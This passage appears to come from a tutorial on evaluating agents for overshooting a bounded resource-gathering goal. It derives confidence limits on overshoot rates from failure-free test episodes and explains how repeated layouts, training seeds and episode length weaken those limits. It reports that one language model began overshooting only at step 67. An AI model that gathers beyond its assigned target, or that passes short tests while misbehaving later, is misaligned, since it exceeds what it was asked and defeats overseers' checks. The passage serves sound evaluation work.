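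Credit only partly explains the agent's behaviour, because shared weights and clipping can change it even when $\Delta$ is zero. The designer should therefore also measure the probability of gathering in a fixed set of situations throughout training. If the probability at three units rises with the probability at two while $\Delta$ after the target stays near zero, the habit of gathering is probably carrying over from two units to three. If the probability at three units drifts in different directions across seeds, noise is more likely.

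### How many episodes are enough

Suppose the agent passes 300 test episodes without once gathering a fourth unit. If its true rate of overshooting is $p$ per episode and the episodes are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. At $p = 0.01$, the chance is 4.9 per cent. Higher rates make the result even less likely, so the designer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, the upper limit after $n$ episodes with no overshoot is

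$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Episodes without an overshoot | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single overshoot in 300 episodes raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. If the designer tests five conditions and wants 95 per cent confidence that all five limits hold, 300 episodes without an overshoot in each condition give a limit of about 1.5 per cent for each.

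An overshoot rate below 1 per cent may still be too high. An agent that overshoots in 0.5 per cent of episodes has a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 test episodes without overshooting. If it then runs 10,000 episodes a day, it will overshoot in about 50 of them.

The calculation also depends on the episodes being independent. If the 300 episodes consist of 30 layouts repeated ten times, and the agent always behaves the same way on a given layout, the designer has only 30 observations and the limit is 9.5 per cent. Running 300 episodes with one agent also doesn't measure how often training would produce an agent that stops. If ten training seeds all produce agents that stop, up to 26 per cent of further seeds might still produce agents that don't, and it would take 59 seeds without a failure to bring that figure down to 5 per cent.

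Finally, the limit holds only for the conditions in the test, including the length of the episode. If each episode has seven spare steps, 300 clean episodes give the agent 2,100 chances to gather too much. Even if every step were independent, the agent could still overshoot in up to 13 per cent of episodes with 100 spare steps. The rate could be higher, because behaviour may change over time. One language model that Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested began to overshoot only at step 67, so a 50-step test would have missed it.
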